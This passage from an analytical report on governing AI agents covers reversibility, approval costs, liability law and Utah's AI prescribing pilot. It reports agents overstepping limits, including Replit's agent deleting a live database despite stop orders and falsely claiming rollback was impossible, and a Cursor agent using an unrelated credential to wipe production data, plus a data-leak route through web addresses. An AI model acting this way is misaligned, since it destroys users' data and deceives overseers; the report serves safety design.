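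| Deleting a file that has a backup | Restore the copy | Changes since the backup are missing, and people may have acted without the file |
| Paying the wrong company | Ask for the money back | The company may refuse, and the right supplier gets paid late |
| Publishing a password | Delete the post and replace the password | Somebody may have copied data while the password still worked |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the previous state exactly: a complete record of that state exists, whoever the agent acts for can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file with a good backup can meet all three, but a published password fails the last one as soon as a stranger reads it.

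Restoring the old state can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four files in which an agent edited one paragraph and someone else later edited another. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit, but when both edits affected the same line, the software had to leave the conflict unresolved.

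Zheng and colleagues give a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository as an example of reversible work, in contrast to an agent that controls a chemical process. Such commits can usually be undone. But in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the standard undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

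### ExxonMobil's data-repair jobs

Zheng and colleagues call the repair jobs in their drilling-data system reversible, but warn that a bad job can corrupt downstream data and cause "silent data-quality regressions". Both statements can be true if "reversible" describes only the job and not its downstream effects.

Suppose a job fills a gap in a pressure sensor's readings with wrong values. Engineers can delete those values and run the job again. But another program may already have used them in a daily report, and an engineer may have changed a drilling plan after reading it. Correcting the sensor data doesn't fix the report or the plan. The company would have to find out who used the wrong values before anyone noticed the error, and the longer that took, the more people may have used them.

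A supervisor shortens this delay, so the word "reversible" would be a poor reason to remove the supervisor later.

### What a measure of reversibility should include

Labeling an action only as reversible or irreversible omits most of these details. A usable measure of reversibility needs at least five parts, illustrated here by a hotel whose agent deletes real bookings while removing duplicates.

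| Part | The hotel, with a tested nightly backup |
|---|---|
| Share of the previous state that is recoverable | Everything except bookings made since the backup |
| Time to notice | A few hours, when a guest arrives and has no booking |
| Time to restore | Three hours |
| Cost | $500 in staff time, and $1,000 to re-enter bookings and compensate guests |
| Who can do it | The database administrator, but not the agent or the front desk |

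People often overlook that reversibility depends on who can restore the previous state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for controlling agents, treats an action as irreversible if the software running the agent can't restore the previous state by itself. By this definition, deleting a file from someone else's server is irreversible even if the server's owner has a copy. This is a sensible default for software that has to decide immediately, but a firm planning for accidents also needs to know whom to contact to undo what the software can't.

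Waghmare and Sufi reduce such details to five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. They would let an agent act alone in the first two classes and never in the last. The classes make rules easier to write, but they are hard to assign. When Sufi used AI assistance to review a sample of tools, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were higher.

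### When is approval worth its cost?

The hotel can use its measure to decide whether a manager should approve each night's deletions. Approval is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent, after any recovery, is greater than the cost of the review:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance of a mistake, d is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, L is the loss that remains after recovery (including the cost of recovering), and C is the cost of the review.

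Suppose the agent would delete real bookings on one night in 500, and the hotel would lose $50,000 if it couldn't restore them. The manager catches 80% of such mistakes, and each review costs $10 of the manager's time. Without a backup, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.002 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $80, which is more than the review costs, so the hotel should require approval.

A tested nightly backup reduces the remaining loss to $1,500. A review then prevents an expected loss of only $2.40, so the agent may go ahead without approval, even though its model, tools and error rate haven't changed.

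Slow detection can reverse this result. Suppose the hotel keeps each nightly backup for six days, as Railway does with daily backups, according to its *Backups*. Staff will soon notice if tonight's bookings are missing, but they may not notice that next summer's are missing until every good backup has expired.

| Situation | Average loss after recovery | Expected loss a review prevents | Require approval? |
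|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | $50,000 | $80.00 | Yes |
| Tested backup, and staff notice every mistake in time | $1,500 | $2.40 | No |
| Same backup, but staff notice a quarter of mistakes too late | $13,625 | $21.80 | Yes |

With these figures, approval becomes worthwhile once staff notice about 10% of mistakes too late. A 10% chance that the backup won't restore has the same effect, so an untested backup may not justify removing the approval step. The hotel could also keep some backups for longer, though restoring an older one leaves more bookings to re-enter. Railway keeps weekly backups for 27 days and monthly ones for 89.

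The result also depends on how reliably the reviewer rejects dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers rejected only 13.6% of them. If the manager did no better, a review in the slow-detection case would reduce the expected loss by about $3.70, which is less than the $10 it costs. The deletions would be just as dangerous, so the hotel would need another safeguard, such as a limit on how many bookings the agent can delete in a night.

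The average loss is a reasonable guide only if the hotel can absorb the worst loss. If losing $50,000 would close the business, the owner should require approval even when the formula doesn't, or prevent the agent from deleting bookings at all.

### What Replit's and Railway's customers thought they could recover

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin's team had told the agent to stop making changes, including eleven times in capital letters. The team had also assumed that test and live data were in separate databases, but Replit used one database for both.

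The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts at the time, which LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually". If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

Replit later separated the two databases, and Replit's documentation now says that the agent can't modify the live one.

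Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms, had the opposite problem with his backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during a routine task in a test environment on April 24, 2026. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. In an unrelated file, it found a credential that Crane had created for managing web domains, and it used that credential to delete the live database through Railway's API.

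PocketOS had volume backups, but according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

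Railway did recover the data, Abdelwahab reported for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, whether or not customers set up their own backups. PocketOS's data had therefore been recoverable, but only by Railway, and the rental firms' Saturday had already been disrupted. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the API.

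Another customer, docrocket-mad, read Railway's explanation and hoped for the same help after a command inside a database destroyed its contents. A forum reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* explained that this case was different because the volume was intact, and Railway couldn't undo individual database commands without backups that the customer had set up.

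With a trial run on a spare database, Lemkin would have learned that the rollback worked, and Crane would have learned that his backups would be lost with the volume. A permission that relies on a backup should therefore state which kinds of loss the backup covers and when someone last restored from it.

### How many agent actions are irreversible?

In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. Claude classified each call using its context, such as the instructions and earlier conversation. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the customers' data.

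The estimate suggests that most calls aren't irreversible enough to need approval. But Claude could judge only from the context it saw, which may not mention a backup or reveal that one has failed. Replit's agent was wrong about whether its own deletion was reversible, though it had far more reason to know than Claude did. Claude also couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one.

A small share of calls can still affect many tasks. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and spread at random, about 55% of tasks with 100 calls would contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true figure could be quite different. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where agents edit files repeatedly and version control makes many changes easy to undo. The share of irreversible calls could rise as agents do more work in other fields.

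### Software designed for undo

Developers can make some actions more reversible. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which an agent writes a draft and the official record stays the same until someone confirms the change. Staff can throw away a bad draft without changing the record.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions, around the user's ability to undo them. They argue that people often find it easier to check a result than to judge code before it runs, so the user looks at the outcome and then decides whether to keep it.

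GoEX has two ways to undo a database change. It can leave the transaction open until the user accepts it, which guarantees a clean reversal but may make other users wait. Or it can have a language model write a reverse operation and test it on a small imitation of the database. Other users can then keep working, but the reverse operation may be wrong. GoEX uses the version-control system Git to undo changes to files. For actions with no reliable undo, such as sending email, it limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's access.

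Newer designs prepare to reverse an action before the agent takes it. *CoAgent* (2026) requires each tool to save whatever it will need to reverse its action, such as a full copy of a database before deleting it. It can't reverse external emails and payments, so it delays them until other agents' earlier work is final. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip. The agent can get a refund on a flight hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email, so the email should wait until the bookings are settled.

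Rolling back an agent can cause new errors. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's surroundings and its record of the conversation to an earlier point. If such a system doesn't track which actions have already affected the outside world, the agent may repeat them, for example by paying a bill twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem and systems that keep a log to prevent it. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, only 27 of 435 works had any rollback mechanism, and fewer could undo effects on the outside world.

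Earlier researchers tried to make agents avoid irreversible changes. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. If R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, the penalty is the average over all s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0). An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with the vase intact, so it receives a penalty even if nobody mentioned the vase. The measure includes only what the agent itself can reach, so it would not count a backup that only Railway can restore.

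### Can many reversible actions become irreversible?

Classifying actions one at a time can miss that actions that are easy to undo individually may be hard to undo together. Suppose an agent changes the category of 200 customer records a day, and an employee can change each one back in a minute. After 60 days, undoing everything by hand would take 200 hours. Restoring a 60-day-old backup would be faster, but it would erase everything the staff had entered since. Anthropic examined calls in isolation, so its study can't detect this problem.

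Actions that are harmless on their own can also leak data when combined. Reading a private file changes nothing, and neither does opening most web pages. But an agent that has read the file can include the file's contents in a web address it requests, which sends them to the site's owner.

Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore takes account of what the agent has already done. Once an agent has read data, the software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested this rule on recorded runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have triggered an approval request for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have raised the number of requests only from 1,895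 to 1,904. The whole improvement came from treating web visits as possible leaks. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the requests.

For gradual changes, an organization can limit how many accumulate before someone checks them, much as the invoice agent's monthly cap limits its total spending. The checks must also happen before the backups expire. If backups expire after six days, a weekly check may come too late for a mistake made just after the previous check. If someone checks the customer records every three days, the agent can make at most 600 changes between checks, which an employee could reverse in ten hours.

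## Who answers for what an agent does?

When nobody can undo an agent's mistake, somebody has to bear the loss, and neither the agent's capability nor its permissions determine who. Suppose the invoice agent pays a forged bill for $1,500. The firm loses that money even if the finance director's rules didn't allow the payment, unless it can recover it from the thief or from another company, such as the agent's developer. A more capable agent might have spotted the forgery, but no agent can repay the money, since it owns nothing.

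The firm also has to decide which of its people answers for the payment, and it can wrongly pick someone who could not have prevented the mistake.

### Responsibility without authority

David Woods and colleagues, who study accidents in complex workplaces, call this a *responsibility-authority double bind*. In *Behind Human Error* (1994), they say it occurs when people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary.

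In one of their examples, the managers of a nuclear power plant told workers after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to follow every written procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers given a bad procedure were in the wrong whether they broke the rule by departing from it or followed it and the job went badly. They got by with what one of them called "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

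A machine that gives advice can create the same problem. Woods and colleagues describe expert systems that diagnose a problem while the operator mostly supplies data. The operator still answers for the diagnosis, but the machine has taken over "effective authority". In hindsight, the operator is at fault if he rejects good advice, follows bad advice, or rightly distrusts the machine but his own solution fails.

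ExxonMobil's oilfield adviser only makes recommendations, so engineers could have to answer for conclusions that are hard to check. An experienced engineer may notice a bad recommendation anyway. A new engineer has the formal authority to reject it but little basis for doing so, and would still be the person who approved the equipment if it turned out to be wrong.

### Why blame falls on the nearest human

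In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that human operators protect automated systems by absorbing the blame when the whole system fails, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error", although the plant's managers had known about the faulty filters that started it.

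In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made a fatal error, but they had spent most of their careers monitoring automation, and neither pilot's control stick indicated what the other pilot was doing. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

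Elish's best evidence is that certification rules determine who will be blamed before any accident happens. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the only failure to record is the pilot's.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

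These are a few well-known accidents, so they can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Elish also writes about public perception, not legal liability. She includes one counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By then, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had had no way to tell that anything was wrong.

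### Measuring a supervisor's influence

Elish compares blame with control but doesn't measure control. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure it in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties an organization gives someone, from *causal responsibility*, that person's actual contribution to the outcome. Their model measures only causal responsibility.

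It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A certain result has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. If an outcome Z has possible values with probabilities p, then

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once you know Y. In the simple form of the model, Y is the machine's recommendation, Z is the final action, and the human's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

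In the general form, Y stands for everything the machine senses, infers and selects. The share is 0 if you can predict every action from the recommendation, and 1 if the recommendation gives no information about the action.

Suppose the firm now has the agent only recommend whether to pay or hold each invoice. The chief accountant decides, and she can overrule the agent whenever she likes. After 1,000 invoices, the results are as follows.

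| | She pays | She holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends paying | 796 | 4 | 800 |
| Agent recommends holding | 1 | 199 | 200 |
| Total | 797 | 203 | 1,000 |

Someone who knows only that she pays 79.7% of invoices has H(Z) = 0.728 bits of uncertainty about her next decision. Someone who also knows the agent's recommendation can predict that decision with 99.5% accuracy, which leaves H(Z | Y) = 0.045 bits. Her share is 0.045 / 0.728, or about 6%, even though no payment leaves the firm without her decision. If she overruled 10% of each kind of recommendation instead of 0.5%, her share would be about 57%.

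Douer and Meyer apply the model to an imaginary weapon whose operator has the final word on every target. The operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. This result is calculated, not observed in real operators, and it assumes the operator knows how good the machine is and relies on it accordingly. The share therefore falls because the operator sensibly relies on the better machine.

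In this example, it also makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. The model leaves out time pressure, which is the main practical difference between the two, but the result is still a reason to doubt that putting a human "in the loop" guarantees them much influence.

The accountant's share is an average over many decisions, so it can't divide the blame for one bad payment. It also measures how much difference she makes, whether or not she improves the decisions. If she decided every invoice by coin toss, her share would be 100%. If the agent were nearly perfect, an accountant who checked every invoice thoroughly would score close to zero, and so would one who approved everything unread, although only the careful one would catch a rare mistake. A low share therefore doesn't prove that the supervisor is powerless, but it is a reason to find out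 what she can check.

### How a principal can owe money for a forbidden act

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, separates what a principal has permitted from what the principal must answer for.

*Actual authority* is the authority the principal has granted. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of legal and policy research, it can be express, as in a direct instruction, or implied by the circumstances. For example, a manager told to run an office may order paper even if nobody mentioned paper.

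An agent has *apparent authority* when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is authorized. Suppose a firm gives an employee the title "purchasing manager" but privately forbids him to spend more than $10,000. He orders a $12,000 machine from a supplier who knows his title but not the limit. The firm generally has to pay, which is fair to the supplier, but it can try to recover its loss from the employee.

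A principal can also become bound by approving an act afterward, which lawyers call *ratification*. A principal may also be liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, regardless of what the agent had permission to do.

### Does agency law fit software?

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law as an "analytic lens" but doesn't argue that courts should simply apply it to AI. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, states that a computer program can't be a legal agent. It calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", but qualifies this with the words "at present". Legal scholars disagree about whether that is still right.

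Some of the rules for human agents would also work well as instructions for software. An agent has to interpret an order according to what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask. Emily's mail agent would have done better under this rule. An agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. That is a sensible default for a software agent that can start copies of itself.

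Agency law's remedies fit AI agents much less well. The firm can sue or dismiss a purchasing manager who ignores his limit, and knowing this gives him a reason to stay within it. An AI agent has no money to lose, and the threat of dismissal may not affect it. Developers could perhaps train an agent to value its own money, but Kolt points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

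Agency law could reward carelessness. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has, so a company might escape liability by leaving its AI agent unsupervised. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. That is a better test for AI agents because a company can't reduce its liability by failing to supervise them.

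A Canadian case shows that a company may have to answer for a statement it never authorized, even if its software isn't a legal agent. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested he could apply for the discount after booking. Air Canada's employees later told him the airline didn't allow this, and he brought a claim.

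In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

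The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer rather than an action such as a payment. The tribunal relied on the airline's own negligence, so it didn't have to decide whether software can have apparent authority. Still, the airline's refund policy didn't protect it, even though the policy forbade what the chatbot offered.

### Borrowing from the law on self-driving cars

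In *Levels of Autonomy* (2024), Soder and colleagues propose an autonomy scale to help lawyers allocate liability for AI agents. They use Britain's Automated Vehicles Act to illustrate how the scale could work, and present their analysis as preliminary. The think tank interface published a version for policymakers with the Ada Lovelace Institute, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025).

The Act is an attractive model because it names a company that answers for each self-driving feature and protects the person in the driver's seat while the feature is driving. If lawmakers copied this structure for invoice agents, a registered company would answer for payments made under stated conditions. The finance director would not be accountable for the agent's errors as long as he used it within those conditions.

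The Act's test would be hard to copy for agents, though. A car does one job, and traffic law describes in detail how to do it legally. Interface's examples of agents' work include scheduling meetings, ordering groceries and coordinating warehouses, and no common set of rules covers these tasks.

A scale could also assign liability to the wrong person. Suppose the user answers for agents at low levels and the provider for those at high levels. Emily's agent was supposed only to advise, so it would have a low level, and she would answer for deletions she never allowed. It would be fairer to ask who permitted the particular action and who made it possible.

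### Can a company plead that the AI acted by itself?

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the section, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, California's labor federation supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

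The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, such as that the company was careless and that this caused the harm. The company may still present evidence that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

A company that can't argue "the agent did it by itself" may instead argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits software whose behavior is so hard to predict. But the company's argument should weaken as evidence accumulates. Agents overstepped in about a fifth of AuthorizationBench's runs, so a company can hardly claim that overstepping in general was unforeseeable, though it might still claim this about a particular action.

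Mondaq's *Who's Liable When AI Takes the Wheel* reports that the European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025 but kept a new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the new directive into national law. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It mainly protects individuals, so it wouldn't help the firm recover its $1,500.

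### Who should answer, and what they need

Courts decide who pays after something goes wrong, but an organization can decide beforehand who answers for each permission. It should name a person rather than "the IT department", because a person can explain a decision. That person also needs enough information to notice a problem, enough time to act and the power to stop the agent. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information. Summer Yue knew what her agent was doing to her inbox, but the messages she sent from her phone didn't stop it.

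For the invoice agent, different people would answer for different things:

| Matter | Who answers | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent makes without asking | The finance director, who set the limits | A list of the day's payments before the bank sends them, and the ability to cancel any of them |
| Payments that need approval | Whoever approves them | The invoice, the purchase order and any recent change of bank details |
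| The agent's bank credential | The head of IT | A record of what the credential allows, and the right to restrict it |
| Faults in the software | A named manager at the supplier, under the contract | Error reports, and the authority to withdraw a faulty version |

The firm can check these conditions with simple arithmetic. Suppose the bank sends 60 queued payments at 6:00 p.m. If the director gets the list at 5:55, he has five seconds per payment, so his power to cancel them is of very little use. He would have three minutes per payment if he got the list at 3:00.

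The firm also needs a log that links each action to the grant that permitted it. An ordinary log might record that the agent used a valid credential to pay $480 for paper. A better one would add that the payment fell under the finance director's grant of January 1, that it brought the monthly total to $13,080, and that nobody had to approve it.

This link matters most when an action has no grant behind it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a working credential, so a list of commands and credentials would have looked normal. In a log with a field for the grant, that field would have been blank. Software that checks for a grant before acting can block such an action as well as record it.

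For approvals, the log should also record the agent's recommendation, what the approver saw and how long the approver took. The firm could then calculate the accountant's share with Douer and Meyer's formula and check whether a low share reflects a good agent or an inattentive accountant.

### When many parties share responsibility

One objection is that no single person is responsible for what an agent does. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway all played a part in the deletion of Jer Crane's database. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem", a term others had already used for government and computing.

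The objection is right that neither Crane nor anyone else was the only cause of the deletion. But naming someone to answer for a permission doesn't make that person the sole cause or require them to pay for everything. Crane's company could answer for where it kept the credential, and Railway for how its API handled deletions. A court could still divide the cost between them, and California's law leaves room for that by allowing evidence of other parties' fault.

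If no one is named as responsible, each party can blame the others. A company may even benefit from a complicated chain of suppliers if the complexity makes responsibility harder to trace. The more parties there are, the more useful it is to settle in advance who answers for which part.

A more serious danger is that the named person will be blamed for failures she had no means to prevent. A firm could write the chief accountant's name beside every payment and give her no time to review them. She should therefore be able to refuse the role in writing if she lacks the information, time or power it requires. The finance director would then have to give her what she needs, reduce what the agent may do, or put his own name beside the payments.

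## When should proven ability change what an agent is allowed to do?

If the invoice agent pays every bill correctly for three months, the finance director will probably want to raise its $2,000 limit. That seems reasonable, since people give new doctors, pilots and clerks more freedom as they prove themselves. Why, then, should a framework separate authority from competence at all?

This objection can rest on any of three claims: that ability is necessary for authority, that it is sufficient, or that evidence of ability is one reason among others to grant authority.

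Authority to do delegated work usually requires ability, because whoever delegates a job wants it done properly. ExxonMobil's rule that capability caps authority is a version of this claim. The ability must be at the particular task, though a trainee may do a task before anyone knows how well they do it, as long as somebody checks the work. The claim doesn't apply to authority that people hold in their own right, so Emily may sort her own mail however badly she does it.

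Ability alone is not enough to authorize an agent to act, as the pharmacist who must call the doctor shows. Eide and Holt imagine a care-home resident telling a robot, "Give me my insulin." They want the robot to refuse politely, call a nurse and record the request, because giving medication is outside its authorized scope. This would be the right response even if the robot could give the injection perfectly.

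Evidence of ability is one consideration in deciding how much authority to give an agent, alongside the possible harm, how easily people can undo it, and who will answer for it. Because ability can justify a change in authority, a framework should keep the two separate. For example, a finance director can follow a rule such as "raise the agent's payment limit after 500 correct payments" only if the firm records the payments and the limit separately.

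### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing such a rule on patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. Under a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses facial photographs and clinical data to choose among preapproved treatments and can't create others.

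Physicians supervise the system less closely at each stage. The press and the state describe the stages differently.

| Stage | Nolla's pilot, as reported in the press | The state's general model for such pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it (100 patients) | Two independent physicians approve each prescription before a pharmacy gets it |
| 2 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily (500 patients) | The AI prescribes, and physicians review its decisions weekly |
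| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Auditors check at least 10% every month, and reviewers check every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

The general model comes from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla's own obligations may differ. They are in the proposal attached to its contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

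Under the state's model, a company must meet performance benchmarks to advance, though the press account makes the stages sound like a matter of counting patients. It can apply to leave stage 1 only if the physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI missed no "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that makes the system block a patient or pass them to a human, for example because the patient is pregnant.

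Many of the rules stay the same at every stage. The AI may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and never pills. It may not treat minors or people with severe acne. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time, and Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm. Every prescription goes out under a physician's license. From stage 2 onward, that physician is responsible for prescriptions that no physician reviewed in advance, so the later reviews have to happen soon enough to correct mistakes.

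An agreement covers one named company, one product and a defined set of tasks, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy, so the grant doesn't extend to other systems that are just as good. The office can end an agreement at any time for any reason. The contract rules out any endorsement by the state, so the grant doesn't certify the AI's ability. Utah also can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs US Food and Drug Administration review.

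Utah has also drafted a law that would classify medical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three categories in the November 24 draft. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system acts first, under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Meaningful review means that a provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

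Nolla's system would probably be assistive in stage 1 and directive in stage 2. In stage 3, when most prescriptions get no review, it would be closer to integrated autonomous. The same software could pass through all three classes, so the classes mainly describe how much authority it has.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the AI makes no serious mistakes with its first 100 patients. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record over n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance to 5%:

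(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For ten cases, the exact formula gives 26%, while the shortcut gives 30%.)

An AI that fails 3% of patients would still get through 100 cases without a failure about one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 cases are too few to establish that. A failure rate of up to 0.6% would mean up to 60 failures among 10,000 patients, which might be tolerable if a failure is a rash from the wrong cream but not if it is a fatal overdose.

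The relevant sample size can also be much smaller than the number of patients, because only patients who should be turned away test a hard stop. If there are ten such patients among the first 100 and the AI catches them all, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run.

Utah has already corrected a related problem in another pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic refills existing prescriptions. The AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it advances separately for each group of medications, after 250 prescriptions in that group. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups and all had been correct, the upper bound on the error rate for each group would have been about 11%. With 250 correct prescriptions in a group, it is 1.2%.

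The agreement rate is weaker evidence than a clean record. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements will be harmless, since two good dermatologists may prefer different creams. Agreement also doesn't prove that the AI was right, because a physician who approved everything without reading it would always agree.

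Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At least one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, Zaid Fadul, is also the company's chief medical advisor, so he has an interest in its progress. The state verifies the key figures itself and has outside auditors examine the decision logs. Having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice would be a stronger check.

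Evidence also accumulates more slowly once the AI has more freedom. If it issues five bad prescriptions in a month and auditors examine a random 10% of all prescriptions, they have only a 41% chance of seeing any of the five. The state therefore also relies on patients and pharmacists to report problems, but they may not notice a treatment that merely works badly.

### What can void the record

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases will be like past ones. Suppose an AI fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 10% of unusual ones, and five of its first 500 patients are unusual. It has about a 36% chance of treating all 500 without a failure, in which case the rule would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.6%. If the company then advertises to patients with harder cases and a fifth of new patients are unusual, the failure rate will be about 2.1% even though the AI hasn't changed, so its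 earlier record will no longer apply.

Software errors also tend to repeat. If the AI misreads photographs of dark skin, it may do so for every patient with dark skin, and testing it on 500 patients with light skin would not reveal the problem. AuthorizationBench found a similar pattern in agents' authorization violations, which recurred on the same tasks.

After a model update, the record belongs to software that the company no longer uses. The new version may be better on average and still fail in cases that the old one handled well. Running the new version on saved cases should catch some of these failures, but developers may have tuned it on the same cases. Sending every update back to stage 1 would be safest, but it would delay safety fixes. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the saved cases and then have physicians approve a smaller batch of new prescriptions.

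New tools also require new evidence. If Nolla's AI could also prescribe pills, its record with creams would show little about whether it checks for dangerous drug interactions. Nolla can't make this change alone under the contract, because any amendment to its proposal must be in writing and signed by all parties.

### How robots would earn autonomy under ARC

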